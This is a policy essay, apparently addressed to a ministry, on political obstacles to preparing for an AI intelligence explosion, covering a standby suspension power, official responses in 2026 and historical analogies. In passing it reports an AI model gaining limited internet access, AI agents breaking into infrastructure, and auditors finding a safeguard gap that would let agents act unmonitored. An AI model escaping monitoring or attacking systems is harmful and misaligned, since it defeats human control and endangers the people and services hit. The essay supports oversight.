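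The officer was then leading a company's intelligence team, and the essay contrasts governments with that company, which moved staff before the invasion. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a company can easily bring staff back, while governments may have wanted to keep sanctions in reserve as a threat. The essay's other examples are all warnings that came true, such as those before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It leaves out leaders who ignored warnings that proved false, although they made the same choice.

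Even so, the incentive could lead a minister to wait for a much higher chance of take-off than the public interest requires. With the ministry's illustrative costs, the country gains from the standby power once the chance of take-off passes 9.1%. Suppose the minister would lose five points of approval for pushing through a power that proved unnecessary. Missing a take-off would lose ten points, but five of those would fall on colleagues and predecessors, leaving the minister with the other five. By the same break-even formula, the minister gains from the power only once the chance passes 5/(5 + 5), or 50%. If the main parties endorsed the power beforehand, so that the minister would lose only one point for a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

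Another remedy is to separate the decision to prepare from the decision to act, as the US response to swine flu in 1976 suggests. After a soldier died at an army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder, officials stopped the programme, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the next administration asked to review the affair, criticised officials for making a single decision to produce and use the vaccine. The officials could have made and stored it, then waited to see whether the disease spread. The ministry's standby power separates the two decisions in this way.

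The Cipher Brief essay recommends holding rehearsals and having senior leaders defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning of something that never happened. It does not test either remedy. Such a defence will be easier if the subordinates wrote down their reasons at the time, because critics will otherwise judge the decision by what happened later.

### Proof that arrives too late

A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain banned the last type in general use in 1999. The European Environment Agency tells this history in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, so by the time the deaths convinced ministers, many later victims had already breathed in the dust. An intelligence explosion could create the same problem because it might happen too fast for governments to act once the evidence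 was clear.

Some officials worry more about regulating a danger that does not exist. In the agency's second volume, from 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found that only four, including the swine flu programme, really were. However, scientists were still arguing about some of the others, and the agency favours precaution. Most of the cases also concerned health or the environment, where officials usually had some physical evidence of harm, so they are a poor guide to how often warnings about an unprecedented event are false.

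Governments handled the ozone layer better. In 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica, they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals in stages and scheduled regular reviews of the evidence. By 1990 the case was much stronger, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. Manufacturers could develop substitutes and inspectors could measure the chemicals in the air, advantages that AI regulators may lack. Even without those advantages, a government can start with a modest measure and set a date for deciding whether to go further.

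### A problem without an owner

In January 2000 the CIA learned that one of the future 9/11 hijackers held a US visa, but it did not have him put on a watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no doctor in charge of the patient. The Cipher Brief essay describes the same gap in general terms. Analysts finish their work when they issue a warning, and nobody has the job of turning that warning into a decision, because ministers only start work when somebody asks them for one.

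US policy on AI could easily develop this gap. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force is led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. The Department of Justice has its own task force, whose duties include preventing conflicts between the department's investigations and working with the White House force, according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bracewell, 2026). In Congress, one bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model, and another would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. If both passed, each secretary could reasonably expect the other to act first.

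In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A prime minister can settle disputes that no single department could win. But he has little time, and the committee is also meant to promote AI's opportunities, so it may spend its meetings on them rather than on the risks.

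Creating a body does not guarantee that anyone in it takes responsibility. The United States founded the National Counterterrorism Center in 2004 to fix the failures that preceded the September 11 attacks. On Christmas Day 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, and a Senate committee found that no agency had seen itself as responsible for tracking all terrorist threats. The ministry can assign responsibility more precisely by listing, beside each stage of its trigger table, the job titles of the person who receives the alarm and the person who decides, a deputy for each, and the number of hours allowed for the decision.

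### Short terms of office

Preparation costs money now, and its benefits may come under a later government. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters in US presidential elections rewarded the president's party for federal spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters have experienced floods and storms but not an intelligence explosion, so they might be even less likely to reward preparation for one.

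A new leader can also cancel what the last one started. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Britain has had three prime ministers since it hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

Laws last longer than executive orders. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 makes the government set limits on emissions about 12 years ahead, so each government inherits targets and must answer to parliament for missing them. The act has outlasted the government that passed it and several that followed, but the Conservatives, who supported it in 2008, promised in October 2025 to repeal it. The ministry should therefore seek votes from parties that might form the next government, even if it can pass the bill without them. A shorter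 bill with wide support may protect the country better over ten years than a stronger one that the next government repeals.

### Fear of rivals

Governments may refuse to slow AI because they expect another country to take the lead. That fear can be reasonable, but governments sometimes misjudge their rivals. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own forces partly in response. By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. A ministry that is told "our rivals will not stop" should ask for evidence, as it would for any other forecast.

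The Trump administration has rejected international regulation while opening talks with China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The name "super intelligence" can mislead because Trump has ordered federal departments to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so in American documents it now covers ordinary chatbots too. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the same talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

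A US-China channel would be most useful if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in is not a deliberate attack. But the September announcements do not define an "incident" or name who will answer the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to talk, but calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

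The leaders met again in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Without a text, generals in either country cannot know which decisions the understanding covers, and neither side can accuse the other of breaking it.

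A narrow agreement can help rivals who distrust each other. In 1972 the US and Soviet navies agreed on rules of conduct at sea, including a ban on simulating attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although the arms race continued. The agreement worked partly because it described specific manoeuvres that a captain could recognise. An AI agreement could list the events that each side must report within a day, such as an AI agent entering a foreign power grid. This might prevent an intelligence explosion from starting a war, though it would not slow the explosion itself.

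### What companies know and what they ask for

Britain has built more independent expertise than most governments. Its AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). But those specialists depend on others for access to the models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House had banned American companies from giving Britain access to their latest models, and lifted the ban after a British minister lobbied against it. A government in that position can lose its best evidence at any time, however much its experts know.

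Employees of AI companies often know more than regulators but may be unable to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns publicly and that ordinary whistleblower protections cover mainly illegal acts. Much of what worries people about AI research is legal, so a law that protects only reports of illegal acts would not help employees who raise those concerns.

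Companies also lobby, and not always for the same thing. In 2022 OpenAI privately asked European officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk, according to documents obtained by *Time* magazine. The following year its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for regulation. A company can also gain from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain such a "moat". So the ministry should ask who would pay for each rule that a company proposes, and whether the company's rivals agree with its account of the facts.

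Outside measurement can expose what companies hide. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on the road and found that one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year. The researchers could obtain the cars without the company's permission, but the law has to give outsiders access to AI systems that developers keep on their own servers for internal use.

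Even inspectors invited by a company may be unable to confirm that it has fixed the problems they find. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the fixes. The ministry's bill could give auditors the right to return and check any fixes a company reports.

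### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

A minister who accepts everything so far may still hear that the whole subject is a distraction. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made this objection early, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A government can in principle deal with both speculative dangers and problems such as disinformation, bias and job losses, but he argues that limited money, attention and political capital force it to choose in practice.

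O'Shaughnessy's main example is the set of voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, which largely excused the companies from dealing with faults in the products they were selling. Altman likewise told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was not meant for existing models, and he avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also fears that treating AI as a national security issue moves decisions into closed meetings that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries, which know most about some of the present harms.

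Researchers have tested part of the objection, the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI catastrophes, AI's present effects or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophes. In 2023 Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, looked at policy, web searches, social media followings and fundraising, and found little sign that interest in present harms had fallen. His evidence cannot show how much that interest would have grown without the talk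 of extinction.

Neither study tests the strongest part of O'Shaughnessy's argument, which is about officials' time. A citizen can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one day fewer for everything else. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. This is some evidence of such a trade-off, but the new priorities were crime and national security, so superintelligence was not the obvious cause.

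Many measures that would help governments prepare for an intelligence explosion would be useful even if AI never improved again. Chan and colleagues propose several, including emergency plans for cyber attacks and labour market disruption, shared incident reports, and tools that help citizens contest unlawful uses of AI. However, their proposed speed limit on capabilities would be hard to justify without the prospect of an explosion.

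The ministry can apply the objection to its own bill one clause at a time. Incident reports would help the victims of ordinary break-ins, but the standby power is aimed mainly at an intelligence explosion, so the ministry has to justify it on that basis. The ministry should also count the staff working on the bill. If eight of its ten AI officials worked on it for six months (illustrative figures), complaints about biased hiring software would probably have to wait, whatever the public thought about the two risks.

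### How much evidence to demand

Another objection is that governments should wait for better evidence before regulating, even though the risk may be real. Thorstad also demands unusually strong evidence for the singularity hypothesis, and warns against assuming that a period of fast growth will continue indefinitely. For example, a well-known model from 1960 fitted past population growth well and implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but growth then slowed.

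But Thorstad's rule is about what people should believe, and a policy can be worth adopting even if the danger is unlikely. On the ministry's figures, reporting is worth its cost if the chance of take-off is at least about 5%, and a sceptic could accept a 5% chance without believing that take-off will happen. The cap is worth its cost only if the chance is above 61.5%, so anyone proposing it needs much stronger evidence. The standard of proof should depend on how much a measure costs and how easily a government can undo it.

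In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Dawn Song and other American researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted governments to ask how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines. They also proposed agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which policies, so asking for evidence need not mean putting off a decision. Song signed the Chan paper two years later.

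Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. If companies control the data, a high standard of proof also rewards secrecy, since a company that discloses nothing can truthfully say that the evidence is weak. The paper concludes that the first rules should produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document what they do and give researchers access.

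California provides a test of the two positions. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to adopt safety plans and be able to shut down their largest models. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He then commissioned a group of experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which relies on transparency and reporting.

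Supporters of evidence-based policy can call this a success, because the state spent the year studying the problem and ended with a law that more people accepted. Critics can reply that the state lost a year and the shutdown requirement. If AI progresses steadily, a better law may be worth a year's delay, but in a take-off that year could be most of the warning time. The ministry therefore has a reason to require reporting now and apply a stricter test to every other measure.

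### Official views from 2009 to 2025

Officials and scientific societies once thought the subject deserved little attention. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American scientific society, asked a panel of researchers to study AI's long-term future. Most of the panel's members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and the panel regretted "a tendency … to dwell on radical long-term outcomes" at the expense of other opportunities and problems, but it recommended more research on verifying how complex systems behave. Eric Horvitz, who commissioned the panel as the association's president, signed the Chan paper in 2026. He had already examined the sceptical case in detail, though one person's signature cannot show how the field has changed.

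The White House reached a similar view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy" and that governments could best prepare by addressing existing problems of safety, privacy and security. It also recommended watching for milestones and asked industry to tell the government when one seemed close. This was a reasonable plan for a distant risk, but President Obama left office three months later, and no law required anyone to follow the recommendation.

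Britain's position changed faster. In March 2023 the government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law. Within months the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was talking about "superintelligent" AI after meeting company leaders. At the summit he hosted that November, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. He also set up the institute that now tests such models. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

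### What changed in 2026

Governments faced both incidents and expert warnings in 2026, and the two had different effects. More break-ins followed the one at Hugging Face in July, including one at an Australian government website. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a breach of the UK's own defences "likely, if not inevitable". That month he promised Parliament stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. These steps would help against break-ins but would not measure automated research.

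The promises were also vague. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The incident reports under consideration might come only from victims such as hospitals, so a company whose agent attacked a hospital might not have to report anything.

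Expert analysis had a clearer effect in November. The AI Security Institute's directors set out their concerns in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and Burnham read its conclusion to MPs. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes that conclusion. The directors remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute had measured the length of cyber task that AI could complete alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length was at first doubling every eight months, but by February was doubling in under five.

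Burnham warned of AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. He put control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, aiming to agree a "Manchester Compact". He had accepted an uncertain warning and repeated the uncertainty in public, which is how a ministry would want a head of government to use its report. But the G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world needed to move faster than that.

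The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some of its services offline. Burnham thought AI had probably helped the attackers, though investigators had not finished their work. The measures give some indication of what prompted them. The review of every department's cyber defences clearly follows from the attack, while the planned compact is much closer to the letter. The £500 million of new money in the Budget covers both testing AI models and defending public services.

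Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, the day after the Chan paper came out. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord commits them to internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls cover hacking and biological and chemical threats but not the automation of research or the pace of progress, so the accord responds much more to the summer's incidents than to warnings about an intelligence explosion.

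The accord contains no means of enforcement, although if a company publicly broke its promise, the FTC might have grounds to accuse it of deceiving consumers. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to adopt minimum standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies meet these deadlines.

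The companies acted faster than governments, but their pauses were short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet in September. It tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. The pause was meant to contain a dangerous system, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to continue.

| Measure | Standing in early December 2026 | Main prompt |
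|---|---|---|
| US order on the term "super intelligence" | Binds federal departments, but changes only words | The administration's wish to promote AI |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with dates for the first steps | Incidents and public concern |
| FTC investigation of AI companies | Uses existing legal powers to demand documents and testimony | Unclear: Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in |
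| Super Intelligence Force | Exists, and must report by about 1 February 2027 | Incidents and public concern |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed, with no published definition of an incident | Shared fear of hacking and misuse |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament; would bind essential services and data centres | Cyber attacks |
| UK incident-response team | Announced | Incidents |
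| Manchester Compact | An aim for 2027 | Expert analysis |

None of these measures requires a company to tell a government how much of its research is done by AI. The EU's powers over general-purpose models do bind companies, but they may not cover systems that a developer uses only internally.

The US Congress may go further. The Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. With a Republican president, any national law will need support from both parties.

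The FRONTIER Act is the proposal closest to the ministry's standby power. A Republican introduced it in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because it covers internal use, it could apply to an acceleration that happened entirely inside a company. But the word "imminent" may delay its use. A company might report that AI had taken over most of its research within six months without an accident, and its lawyers could argue that no catastrophe was imminent. The secretary would then have to wait for stronger proof while the research continued. The ministry could avoid this delay by writing its own triggers into the bill, so that the authority can act on confirmed signs of acceleration.
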